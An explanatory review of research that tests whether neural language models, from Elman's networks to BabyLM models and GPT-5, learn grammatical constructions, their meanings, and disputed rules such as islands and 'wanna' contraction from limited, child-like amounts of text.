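In "pretty baby", "ty" is quite likely after "pre", but almost any syllable can come after "ty". A drop in transitional probability is therefore a clue that a word has ended. In one experiment, infants heard a stream of nonsense syllables without pauses, where these drops were the only sign of word endings. After two minutes, they could tell the words from other sequences in the stream. Pannitto and Herbelot (2022), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Validate Usage-Based Theories of Grammar Acquisition?*, list this among the findings that closely link what children learn to what they hear.

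A learner can use transitional probabilities to find words, but not to group them into kinds such as nouns and verbs. Six years earlier, Jeffrey Elman had shown how a neural network could learn these groups too. His simple recurrent network predicted the next word in short artificial sentences. It processed each word together with its own internal state from the previous word, which gave it a memory of the sentence so far. The network received no information about nouns and verbs, but its internal states for nouns came to resemble each other, as did those for verbs. Today's language models have a different design but also learn by predicting the next word.

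### Programs that write their constructions down

A network's knowledge is hard to read, so some researchers build learners that produce an explicit list of constructions. Dunn (2022), in *Exposure and Emergence in Usage-Based Grammar*, ran one on 35 languages. The program labels each word in three ways: as the word itself, by its part of speech, and by a group of words with similar meanings. It then measures how strongly each pair of neighboring labels goes together:

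ΔP = P(X | Y present) − P(X | Y absent)

In a hypothetical example, if "to" makes up 90% of the words after "due" and 2% of the words after anything else, ΔP is 0.88. Starting from each word in a sentence, the program extends a sequence while ΔP stays above a threshold. It can use any of the three labels at each step, so "write a book" might yield "write + determiner + noun" or "verb + determiner + noun". For each stretch of text, the version with the strongest total association becomes a candidate.

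The program compares grammars by their description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the grammar G plus the number needed to encode the text D with its help:

description length = L₁(G) + L₂(D | G)

The Bayesian learner made the same trade-off between simplicity and fit on speech to Adam, because taking negative logarithms turns its product of two probabilities into a sum like this one.

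The resulting patterns range from "due + preposition + determiner + noun" ("due to the fact") to whole sentences of the form "X is the Y of Z". Some, such as the pattern behind "hides in the bushes and", have no obvious function. Dunn accepts these because constructions need not be complete phrases, but the term "construction" fits some of them only loosely because the program never pairs a pattern with a function.

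Dunn increased the amount of text in steps of 100,000 words up to 2 million, separately for Wikipedia, web pages and Twitter. The first step, a twentieth of the text, contained on average 16.3% of the final vocabulary but only 4.5% of the final constructions. Vocabulary growth then slowed, while the number of constructions kept rising almost in proportion to the text, with no sign of leveling off. For most languages, the grammars from different sources also became more alike, which suggests that the program was finding patterns of the language and not just of one source.

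The program also has a large head start over a child, because it starts with categories like noun and verb, which a child has to build on the usage-based account. Its parts of speech come from an existing tagger, and its meaning groups come from word representations that other researchers had trained on much more text. The text it learns from is also written by adults for adults.

Van Eecke and Beuls (2026), in *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora*, do include meaning. They work in Fluid Construction Grammar, a software framework for constructions that a program can use to interpret sentences. Their program builds three linked constructions from "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories". One matches the verb "tell", one matches the arrangement of speaker, verb, hearer and message whatever the verb is, and one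 supplies the meaning "pass along information". With these, the program can interpret "Moses told the people every command in the law". If it later finds "give" in the same arrangement, it links "give" to the construction it already has for that arrangement.

The program learned 40,688 constructions from 154,391 utterances. Almost half of the constructions occurred only once. The links between constructions also record how often they occurred together. The double object construction occurred 650 times with "give", 128 times with "tell" and never with "explain", which fits with "explain me this" sounding wrong. A grammar learned this way scored about 76 out of 100 for identifying verb senses and who did what in 1,000 utterances kept out of training.

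This program starts with even more information than Dunn's. A parser supplies the phrases of each sentence, and human annotators have marked the sense of each verb and the role of each participant. In effect, the annotators have already read the intentions that Tomasello's theory leaves the child to work out. Their annotations also limit what the program can learn, because they tie every meaning to a particular word. Nothing in the data records that in "The teacher shouted the children into a queue" the sentence pattern adds the idea of causing motion. The program therefore misses this construction, which also explains how someone can sneeze foam off a cappuccino.

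### How prediction groups words and phrases

A language model trains on text that isn't labeled with parts of speech or meanings. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and combines the vectors of the words so far to predict the next word. Suppose it trains on "the dog slept" and "the cat slept". Each time, training adjusts the network to make "slept" more probable. Because the network uses the same internal numbers to turn both "dog" and "cat" into predictions, these adjustments tend to push the two vectors in similar directions. Over many sentences, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If the model then trains on "the dog yawned", "the cat yawned" becomes more probable too.

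The same goes for phrases, because the network also computes vectors for sequences such as "a few days". A bigram model counts each pair of words separately, so "dog yawned" has no effect on "cat yawned". In a network, every training sentence changes numbers that the network also uses for other sentences, which is how one sentence can provide indirect evidence about another. This effect isn't always helpful, and it may be why sentences like "made her laugh" sometimes made "laughed her" more probable in the preemption experiments.

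To find constructions, a learner must do more than group similar words, because the meaning of a sentence pattern belongs to the whole arrangement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, tested whether a network can learn which contexts an arrangement itself typically appears in. They invented a language with two three-word structures, BAA and ABA, where each letter stands for a class of words. Words of class M appeared near BAA, and words of class N appeared near ABA. Both structures contain two A words and one B word, so M and N differ only in the arrangement they appear near.

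A small network learned to fill in missing words in this language. After 4,000 training steps it had separated A from B but still treated M and N as one class. By step 39,200 it had also separated M from N. When the researchers replaced every BAA with ABA, a network never separated M from N, even with fifteen times as much training. So a network can learn a structure and then learn what tends to occur around it, which is the closest a text-only learner can get to learning its function. But the test is a little easier than it looks, because the pair AA occurs only in BAA and the pair AB only in ABA, so the network only had to notice a pair of neighbors rather than a whole structure.

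### "A beautiful five days"

The rare English construction in "a beautiful five days" is a good test of whether a learner without innate grammar can find constructions in text. The article "a" goes with a plural noun, and the adjective comes before the number, whereas the usual order is "five beautiful days". The adjective is required, so "a five days" is wrong. Colors sound odd in this construction ("a blue five pencils"), apparently because the adjective has to describe the group as a whole, and a color describes each pencil.

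Mahowald (2023), in *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments*, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on these facts. His prompt contained eight sentences marked "good" or "bad", followed by a test sentence, and he used the probability of the model's answer as a rating. Asking a model directly can underestimate its grammatical ability, so he first tried the method on a standard collection of linguists' examples. The model's ratings matched the linguists' judgments 84% of the time, close to the 86% agreement among people.

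GPT-3 and human raters both judged the construction as good as the ordinary word order and gave lower ratings to four faulty versions: one with the number and adjective swapped, one without the adjective, one without "a", and one with a singular noun. People rated the four about equally bad, whereas GPT-3 rated the versions with the swapped order and the missing "a" higher than the other two. Both also gave low ratings to color and size words in the construction. GPT-3 rated "a mere beautiful five days" higher than "a beautiful mere five days", and people had no clear preference, although linguists had claimed that the second is better.

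GPT-3's training data was so large that it might have included many of these phrases. To test whether a model needs such examples, researchers can use filtered training, in which they try to remove every example of the construction from the training text. They also need controls, because their search may miss some examples and because any model can get worse with less text.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with a collection of 100 million words, roughly a human amount. Their search found 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of the utterances. For testing they used 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that were not in the training text. They scored each phrase as follows:

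score = (1 / length) × log [P(phrase | preceding words) / P(phrase from word frequencies alone)]

Dividing by the second probability keeps a phrase from getting a low score just because its words are rare. A model got an item right only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty versions, which here included one without the number. Guessing would succeed one time in sixteen.

| Model | Correct |
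|---|---|
| Trained on the full text | 70% |
| Trained without the 2,448 examples | 47% |
| Trained with each example changed to the order "five beautiful a days" | about 43% |
| Guessing | 6.25% |
| Models that count sequences of two or four words | 0% |

The drop from 70% to 47% shows that direct evidence matters, but 47% is still far above chance. Models trained on the scrambled order got only 37% right when tested on that order. They did better on the real construction, even though they had never seen it. Missed examples don't seem to explain this, because the results hardly changed when Misra and Mahowald deliberately left 300 scrambled phrases in the text.

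### Where the knowledge came from

If the models had not seen the construction, they must have learned about it from something else. Misra and Mahowald removed several related patterns, one at a time, along with the construction itself:

| Also removed | Instances in the text | Effect on the construction's score |
|---|---|---|
| "the usual forty dollars" | 15,781 | almost none |
| "a few plums" | 55,373 | large drop |
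| "a few plums" and "six months is a long time" | 62,744 | large drop |
| enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | 571,874 | large drop |
| the same amount of other text, chosen at random | 571,874 | smaller than the large drops |

Like "a beautiful five days," both "a few plums" and "six months is a long time" treat several things as one unit. Linguists had already connected these patterns by meaning, so it is striking that a network trained on text used the connection too. "The usual forty dollars" looks more like "a beautiful five days" but apparently contributed little to learning the construction. Part of what the models learned was simply that adjectives follow "a" about fifteen times as often as numbers do. Removing related patterns from the training text made much less difference when the models had seen the construction itself.

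Misra and Mahowald also split the 2,448 examples in half. Models trained on the half with more varied words gave higher scores to new examples, as Bybee's view of type frequency predicts. Variety in the numbers, however, made little difference.

The findings support learning from experience, but they don't show which theory of grammar is right. Misra and Mahowald point out that the findings also fit a generative analysis that derives rare patterns from common ones. The tests concern form, so different experiments are needed to find out whether models know what such constructions mean.

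### Short phrases first

Learners can also get indirect evidence from a general tendency in the language. English speakers can say "She gave the boy a book" or "She gave a book to the boy", a choice linguists call the dative alternation. They tend to put the shorter phrase first, so almost nobody would say "She gave the boy who signed up for class and was excited it". Speakers could learn this preference directly, from sentences with "give" and similar verbs, or indirectly, from English's general tendency to put short phrases before long ones.

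*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on about 88 million words of text, altered in different ways. In the table, a negative number means the model preferred to put shorter phrases first, and a number further below zero means a stronger preference.

| Training text | Length effect | Reliably different from zero? |
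|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | −0.174 | yes |
| Every dative sentence in both orders | −0.081 | yes |
| Every dative sentence in the opposite order | −0.012 | no |
| No dative sentences | −0.048 | yes |
| No verbs with two phrases after them | −0.056 | yes |
| As above, all sentences reordered with short phrases first | −0.064 | yes |
| As above, reordered at random | −0.017 | no |
| As above, reordered with long phrases first | 0.010 | no |
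| As above, long phrases first and the main word of each phrase last | 0.055 | yes |

Direct evidence clearly matters, since the preference for putting short phrases first is strongest with ordinary text. But a weaker preference remained when the text had no dative sentences. Even tens of thousands of dative sentences in the opposite order canceled the preference without reversing it, presumably because the rest of the text still favored short phrases first.

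The reordered texts test that explanation. In the last of them, "He uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop" becomes "the shop from the green melon to eat a fork he uses". Even with this strange language, the models' preferences followed its general order, and differences in how well the models predicted their own text did not explain the pattern. As a control, models trained on randomly ordered text had no reliable length preference, so the preference doesn't seem to come from the network's design.

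People may put short phrases first because those are easier to plan. If so, the models learned the pattern without sharing its cause. They can do this only when the pattern appears in text. In "the nephew of the teacher that was divorced", English speakers tend to think the teacher was divorced, while Spanish speakers tend to choose the nephew in the equivalent sentence. Pannitto and Herbelot report that Forrest Davis and Marten van Schijndel found no such difference between networks trained on the two languages. Both chose the teacher, because in written Spanish such clauses more often describe the nearer noun. After the researchers balanced the two readings in the training text, a network could learn the Spanish preference.

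### Searching for helpful sentences

In both sets of experiments, the researchers had to guess which patterns might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for them in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using influence functions, which estimate how a model's preferences would change if one training sentence counted slightly more. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the direct examples, found the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, and retrained their models without those 60,000. In every case, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

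The influential sentences resembled the test sentences more in grammatical structure than in vocabulary. For example, one of the most influential sentences for the choice between "this sketch" and "this sketches" was "It is not positioned to compete with those products". For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing the indirect evidence hurt performance more than removing 60,000 direct examples. But that comparison favors the indirect evidence, because the researchers picked the most influential indirect sentences and a random sample of the direct ones. The largest losses also tended to involve phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

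Other results are less encouraging. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Miyu Oba and colleagues in which models learned from direct examples such as "⟨new word⟩ loves herself" but failed to generalize from indirect ones. Bonial and colleagues' models likewise had trouble extending the restriction on "asleep" to invented adjectives. This may be because a network has had little chance to learn a useful vector for a new word, so evidence about familiar words barely affects how it handles the new one. "A beautiful five days" may be easier because all its words are familiar and only the combination is new.

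### What the designers supply

These networks start without categories such as noun and verb, a list of possible constructions, or a rule that grammar depends on phrases. They do start with an architecture, a training objective, and a method for adjusting their internal numbers, all chosen by their designers. Misra and Mahowald's models have twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, which let the network use information from earlier words when it processes a later one. The training objective rewards the network only for predicting the next token.

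Before training, a separate program divides the text into tokens, in this case from a vocabulary of 16,384. The text already has spaces and punctuation, so the network doesn't face the problem Saffran's infants solved. The network can also go through the same text up to twenty times, whereas a child hears most utterances once.

These choices give a network an inductive bias, which affects what it learns. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, transformers, the type of network behind current language models, may rely on different evidence than LSTMs, an older type. Pannitto and Herbelot note that LSTMs with some syntax built in tend to do better than those without. They also cite Jennifer Hu and colleagues, who concluded in 2020 that a network's design matters more for learning syntax than the amount of text it is trained on.

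None of the transformer's components refers to grammar, and engineers use the same basic design for images and proteins. But its inventors developed it for translation, and others adopted it because it handled language well, so it may have unintended biases that suit language.

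## Do language models know what constructions mean?

A construction pairs a form with a meaning, and the experiments on "a beautiful five days" tested mainly the form. A model can learn which words go where in a pattern without learning what the pattern means. For example, someone who knows the form of "let alone" expects a negative before it, as in "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid", so "Max will eat shrimp, let alone squid" sounds wrong. Someone who knows the meaning can also tell from the first sentence that Max is even less likely to eat squid than shrimp. Constructionists think people learn form and meaning together, so a model that has learned only the form knows only part of the construction.

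### Three kinds of test

| Test | What researchers do | Flaw it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the construction in the vectors a model computes | The model's answers may not show everything it has learned | The probe may rely on individual words, or on information the model never uses |
| Minimal pairs | Compare the probabilities of two sentences with nearly the same words | Cues from individual words | The right preference may reflect form alone |
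| Inference | Give the model a sentence and see which conclusion it favors | Credit for recognizing the form | The model may misunderstand the question, or answer it from general knowledge |

Cues from individual words are a serious problem for probing studies. Because "put" is so common in the caused-motion construction, a probe could identify many examples from that word alone. Good studies therefore use sentences in which the individual words aren't enough to identify the construction.

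### BERT and "the more, the merrier"

The first studies used BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018. It learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. *CxGBERT* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT could tell if two sentences contain the same construction. The test used about 21,700 constructions, such as pronoun + "didn't" + verb + "how", from an earlier version of Dunn's program. After training on just 500 pairs of sentences, BERT was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler network trained on all the pairs reached 62%.

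However, this training changed BERT. When the researchers kept BERT fixed and trained only a classifier on top of it, accuracy fell to 69%. They inferred that the knowledge lies in BERT's inner layers, but BERT may have learned some of it from the test's training pairs.

They also trained new copies of BERT on sentences grouped by construction instead of by Wikipedia article. These copies did about as well on ordinary language tasks as copies trained on the articles. The researchers took this as a sign that ordinary text already supplies information about constructions, though the scores would also be similar if the tasks didn't require that information.

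The bigger problem is the list of constructions, which no linguist had checked, as Weissweiler, He and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*. It includes patterns like preposition + "his", which Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues themselves doubted were constructions, because they have no clear meaning. So the study shows that BERT can recognize many recurring patterns, but not that it knows what any of them mean.

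Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, tested BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, separately on the form and the meaning of the comparative correlative, the construction in "the more, the merrier". To test form, they paired phrases like "The harder the two cats fight" with "The harder two fight the cats", which has the same words but isn't the construction. Probes could tell the two apart from the third layer on in all the models. On varied sentences from the web, the probes were at least 80% accurate from the middle layers on.

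The test of meaning used short passages like this invented one: "The taller you are, the happier you are. The shorter you are, the sadder you are. Anna is taller than Ben. Therefore, Anna is ___ than Ben." The researchers compared the models' probabilities for the two words that could fill the gap, here "happier" and "sadder". They picked the names and adjectives at random, so general knowledge was little help.

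Most of the models scored close to 50%, which is chance. The larger BERT was right 67% of the time when the correct adjective came last, and 37% when the wrong one did. One version of DeBERTa nearly always chose the same adjective, even after the researchers swapped the adjectives to make the other one correct.

To correct for such biases, they divided each adjective's probability by its probability in a similar passage that gave no basis for an answer. They still found that no model scored clearly above chance. This seems to understate the result for the larger RoBERTa, which scored 70%, 78% and 69% on three versions of the test with one of the corrections. But a model could get these scores by repeating whichever adjective had appeared with "taller", without understanding that one quality depends on the other. So in 2022 there was good evidence that these models had learned the construction's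 form, but very little that they had learned its meaning.

### What a hidden word can show

Probes need training, and a model can fail an inference test because it doesn't understand the task. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, avoided both problems by hiding a word and looking at the probability RoBERTa gave it. They call this the word's global affinity:

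global affinity of wᵢ = P(wᵢ | all the other words in the sentence)

If a construction requires a particular word, that word should have a high global affinity. They tried this on three kinds of sentence that look alike:

- "It was so big that it fell over": the size caused the fall.
- "I was so happy that I was freed": being freed caused the happiness.
- "I was so certain that I saw you": neither caused the other.

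In 2024 Shijia Zhou and colleagues reported that language models, including GPT-4, did not reliably understand these differences. But only the first kind of sentence requires "so", since "very" would fit the other two. Rozner and his co-authors hid "so" and used a probability of 0.78 for the hidden word as the cut-off. After they corrected some mistakes in the data, this separated the first kind from the others in 272 of 277 sentences.

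They also measured how much the prediction for one hidden word changes when a second word is hidden too. In all 31 sentences they tried, such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", hiding the "that" before the result changed the prediction for "so" more than hiding any other "that" did.

The older RoBERTa clearly picks up a distinction that researchers thought newer models had missed, but this doesn't show that it has learned the meaning. It could learn that "very" doesn't fit in "It was ___ big that it fell over" without learning that the size caused the fall. Zhou and colleagues asked about causes, so both results can be right.

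The measure is also an imperfect way to find constructions. Rozner and colleagues note that "hardware" and "hammer" affect each other in a sentence about shopping, though they don't form a construction. Conversely, the band name "Green Day" is a fixed expression, but its words have low affinity unless something else in the sentence suggests a band.

RoBERTa learned from about 30 billion words, far more than any child hears. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, therefore repeated the tests on eight models from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on 10 or 100 million words. The table gives the average probability of the hidden word for the winning design, GPT-BERT, and for the larger RoBERTa:

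| Hidden word | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let" in "let alone" | 45.3% | 94.7% | 98.5% |
| "much" in "much less" | 5.9% | 62.3% | 93.5% |
| a noun in phrases like "day upon day" | 17.7% | 81.3% | 94.4% |
| "at" in sentences like "He kicked at the ball" | 10.7% | 19.1% | 43.4% |

The results for the nouns in the third row are good evidence of generalization, because the phrases tested did not occur in the 100-million-word model's training text. The low figures for "at" are partly due to the test, since other words also fit in "He kicked ___ the ball".

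"Much less" was harder than "let alone" even though it occurred more often in that text (765 times against 439). Only about 13% of its occurrences were the construction, as in "He can't walk, much less run". The rest were ordinary comparisons, like "John worked much less than Mary". Difficulty seems to depend on how often a learner meets the construction and how easily it can be confused with something else, not just on how often the words occur together.

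### "Let alone" and its relatives

These measures show that a model predicts the right words, but not that it understands them. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested both form and meaning in models they trained on 100 million words, in which "let alone" occurred fewer than 300 times.

To test form, they compared "let alone" with "and". Removing the negative should make "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" unacceptable, but not the version with "and". They also tried joining two full clauses and moving the phrase to the front of the sentence. The models were right 99%, 88% and 97% of the time on the three tests. An item counted as correct only if the model was right with the colors in both orders, so guessing would give 25%.

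The models could learn most of this from indirect evidence. When the researchers removed every sentence with "let alone", "much less", "never mind" or "not to mention" from the training text, the scores were still between 92% and 98%. When they removed every sentence with "let" or "alone", two of the three scores fell below 10%, which isn't surprising, since the models had never seen two of the words in the test.

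The test of meaning began with sentences like "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses". A model that understands this sentence should expect the text to say next that the black pair costs more. The models got only 4.9% of items right. A score can fall so far below 25% because a model that favors one color, for example, gets one of the two orders wrong every time. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, scored 94% when the researchers asked it the question in a prompt.

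Scivetti and colleagues say that people don't show this gap between form and meaning, but they didn't test any children. Rozner and his co-authors estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so it is fairer to compare the models' knowledge of "let alone" with a teenager's than with a toddler's. A teenager has also had years of experience of what things cost.

Another possible reason for the failure is that nothing about red or black sunglasses suggests a difference in price. A model might have learned what "let alone" means and still not identify which scale the sentence is about. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses new sentences with an obvious scale, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". A model that has learned what "let alone" means should predict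 that lifting the tiny rock is easier.

Of course, any model that knows about rocks should expect that anyway. To separate the construction from general knowledge, the researchers compared each sentence with one that had "or" in place of "let alone". Here is an invented example, with surprisal in bits:

| | After "let alone" | After "or" |
|---|---|---|
| "Lifting a tiny rock is harder..." | 9.0 | 8.5 |
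| "Lifting a tiny rock is easier..." | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Difference | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The model favors "easier" in both cases, but it is right only because "let alone" makes the difference larger. By this measure, guessing would give 50%. The researchers tested 36 models on "let alone" and the three related expressions. These are the average scores for some of them, with size given in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

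| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 260 billion | 95.7% | 51.1% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 260 billion | 99.4% | 52.0% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 260 billion | 96.4% | 86.7% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Ettin (masked) | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 96.0% | 60.6% |

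So text alone can teach a model what "let alone" means, and the model doesn't have to be huge. But all of these models were trained on thousands of times as much text as the ones that failed on the sunglasses example. Even the smallest Pythia model handled the form correctly, while only some of the larger models handled the meaning.

The largest Pythia's score for form also peaked early in training, while its score for meaning rose much later. The gains in meaning tended to coincide with gains in knowledge of physical relations (a correlation of 0.48). By the end of training, the model could use "let alone" even when the sentence went against common sense, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one".

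This order doesn't fit well with the idea that a learner acquires form and meaning together. But the test of meaning also requires knowledge of rocks and weights, so it may be harder for that reason. A fairer comparison would use tests of form and meaning that are equally difficult in other respects.

### The same syntax with another meaning

"Let alone" is recognizable by its two fixed words, but more abstract constructions have none, and the same arrangement of words can belong to different constructions. "He hammered the metal flat" is a resultative, because the hammering made the metal flat. "I bought the apples fresh" has the same syntax, but buying apples doesn't make them fresh.

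*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models draw the right conclusions from such sentences. The first set had 435 items from eight constructions, including sentences with less common verbs, such as "I brushed my hair smooth". The model had to decide, for example, whether this sentence implies that the brushing made the hair smooth. The second set had 99 items with the same syntax as five of those constructions but a different meaning.

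| | First set | Same syntax, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1 | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| Agreement between the researchers | 90% | 83% |

The last row, which the researchers label "human", shows how often one researcher agreed with another's answers, not how ordinary speakers performed. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the first set to 96% but did not raise its score on the second.

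They conclude that models apply the meaning of the more common construction too widely. GPT-4o, for instance, rejected the statement that the apples "were completely fresh before I bought them", as if buying them had made them fresh. A careful reader might also hesitate over the word "completely", but the researchers agreed on 83% of these items, so awkward wording can't explain the whole drop. They had no counts to show that the second set of constructions is rarer, so their explanation for the errors is still a guess.

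The results are for models from 2024, but they show that the first set can't test whether a model takes into account what the verb and the adjective mean, as people do. A model could get "He hammered the metal flat" right by treating every sentence of that shape as a resultative.

### What separates the successes from the failures

To compare more constructions across more models, *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) introduces about 43,000 test items for nine constructions. For example, after "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model should assign a higher probability to Gianna than to Nancy as the person who provided the receipt. Other versions swap the names or test for the recipient, so a model can't do well by always choosing the first name. GPT-5 helped write the sentences, and native speakers confirmed the expected answers in 97% of a sample of 896.

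BabyLM models scored near chance. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters, did much better but still failed on some constructions. GPT-5, from 2025, got most of them right. Its score isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers had to test it with prompts, and it may have had an advantage on test sentences it wrote itself.

Model size makes a clear difference. In the Pythia family, whose models all learned from the same text, scores for most constructions began to rise at around 1.4 billion parameters. Scores for "let alone" and the comparative correlative improved only in the larger models. Other factors matter too, since the 400-million-parameter Ettin beat the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by more than 30 percentage points in the "let alone" experiments.

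More text also helps, but less predictably. Oba and Sugawara tracked two OLMo 2 models' scores during training on CxMP and on BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs that tests grammar. The models reached about 80% on BLiMP after 50 billion tokens and then hardly improved, while their CxMP scores kept rising until the end of training. Partway through, the models relied for a time on shortcuts, such as choosing the nearest name. But Scivetti and colleagues found no clear effect of the amount of text once they accounted for model size. OLMo 2 learned from about fifteen times as much text as Pythia but did worse on "let alone".

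Rare constructions take longer to learn. The largest Pythia made steady progress on "let alone", the most common of the four related expressions, and was slower with the others. But by the end of training it scored 96% on "never mind", the rarest, and 93% on "not to mention", which is about three times as common. For a large model with enough text, rarity seems to delay learning more than prevent it.

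How researchers ask the question can matter as much as any of these. Questions in a prompt suit models trained further to follow instructions, but small models may not be able to interpret them at all. Even for large models, this training doesn't always help. It improved Llama 3.1's scores on abstract patterns such as caused motion, but lowered them on "let alone" and the comparative correlative.

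Familiar words also make the task easier. When Oba and Sugawara replaced the main words in four constructions with invented ones, Llama 3.1 70B's scores dropped sharply, though they stayed slightly above chance. Edward Kako found in 2006 that people can get some meaning from sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". Nobody tested people on the CxMP version with invented words, so the size of the gap between people and the model is unknown. The newer GPT-5.4 did worse than people when it had to reinterpret invented nouns.

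The strongest models of late 2026 therefore remain untested on most of these tasks. They may not share the failures of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and o1, just as GPT-5 did not share the failures of 2022. But a new large model would not settle the question about children, because it would have read far more words than they hear. A more useful test for that question would be a model trained on 100 million words together with pictures or conversation. It could show whether the small models failed on "let alone" because they had too little text or because they had only text.

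## Can language models learn the disputed rules from a child's amount of language?

The poverty of the stimulus argument is about what children hear, so a model that learns a disputed rule from trillions of words doesn't refute it. The model might have learned the rule from sentences too rare for a child to hear often enough. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* gives three estimates of how many words children hear by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. Llama-3-70B was trained on more than 100,000 times the highest estimate.

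In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, models train on an amount of text much closer to the amount of language a child hears. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best model, GPT-BERT, gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability in 81% of BLiMP's minimal pairs after training on 10 million words and in 86% after training on 100 million. People score about 90%.

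Even these models don't learn under quite the same conditions as a child. Only about 19% of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech, and about 10% was speech to children. The competition's rules now allow ten passes through the text, so a model trained on a 100-million-word text may process a billion words in total. BLiMP mostly tests patterns that are common in any kind of text, so a good score on it doesn't show whether a model has learned the disputed rules.

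### Islands, reflexives and "wanna"

Besides the question rule, nativists often cite three other things that children seem to learn without direct evidence:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Reflexive binding | The boy said the girl likes herself | The boy said the girl likes himself |
| "Wanna" contraction | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

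Islands are phrases that limit displacement. In "What did the girl say that he likes?", hearers understand "what" as the object of "likes". Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "likes" the gap. A filler can be far from its gap, but an island can't contain a gap if the filler is outside the island. A clause that begins with "after" is an island, so "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is unacceptable even though its meaning is clear. Chomsky proposed the subjacency principle partly to explain islands. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2015 review in which generative linguists repeated the claim that statistical methods without certain built-in formal structures could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?"

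In reflexive binding, words like "himself" normally have to refer to someone in their own clause. In the example, the boy is outside the clause about liking, so only "herself" fits. The nearest noun can be the wrong one, as in "The man who helped the girl hurt himself", where "girl" is nearest but "himself" refers to the man.

English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to kiss?" to "Who do you wanna kiss?", but they can't shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?" In the second question, "who" is the person laughing, so there is a silent gap between "want" and "to". On the usual generative analysis, this gap prevents the two words from merging. Children judge such sentences as adults do by just under age four, although some keep producing the wrong form.

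### Testing four rules on the same models

Yang and colleagues built POSH-Bench to test these three rules and the question rule. It has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine sentence types, all made from templates with common words. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence lower surprisal per word.

To train the models, they assembled four texts. Three have 10, 30 and 50 million words, which match low, middle and high estimates of what children hear by age five, and the fourth has 100 million. About three quarters of each of the three smaller texts is transcribed speech, including speech to children, subtitles and phone calls. The rest comes from stories, books and an encyclopedia in simple English.

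They made two versions of the smaller texts. One version omits all questions with a relative clause attached to the subject, and all sentences with two or more nouns or pronouns before a word like "herself". The other keeps these sentences at their natural rates, about 0.2% for the questions and 0.07% for the reflexives. They identified no direct evidence to remove for islands and "wanna", so the comparison covers only two of the four rules.

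These are the average scores of transformers trained on the texts, with the original GPT-2 for comparison. Guessing would give 50%.

| | 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 50 million words, direct evidence removed | 100 million words, direct evidence left in | GPT-2 (40 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Reflexives | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% |
| Questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
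| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% |

All four scores at 10 million words are reliably above chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can "extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone". This claim is too strong for questions. They also trained a simple model that only counts sequences of up to five words. At 10 million words, it scored 61% on questions, better than the transformer, and 77% on "wanna", about the same as the transformer. So a model can score above chance on these two rules without any knowledge of phrases.

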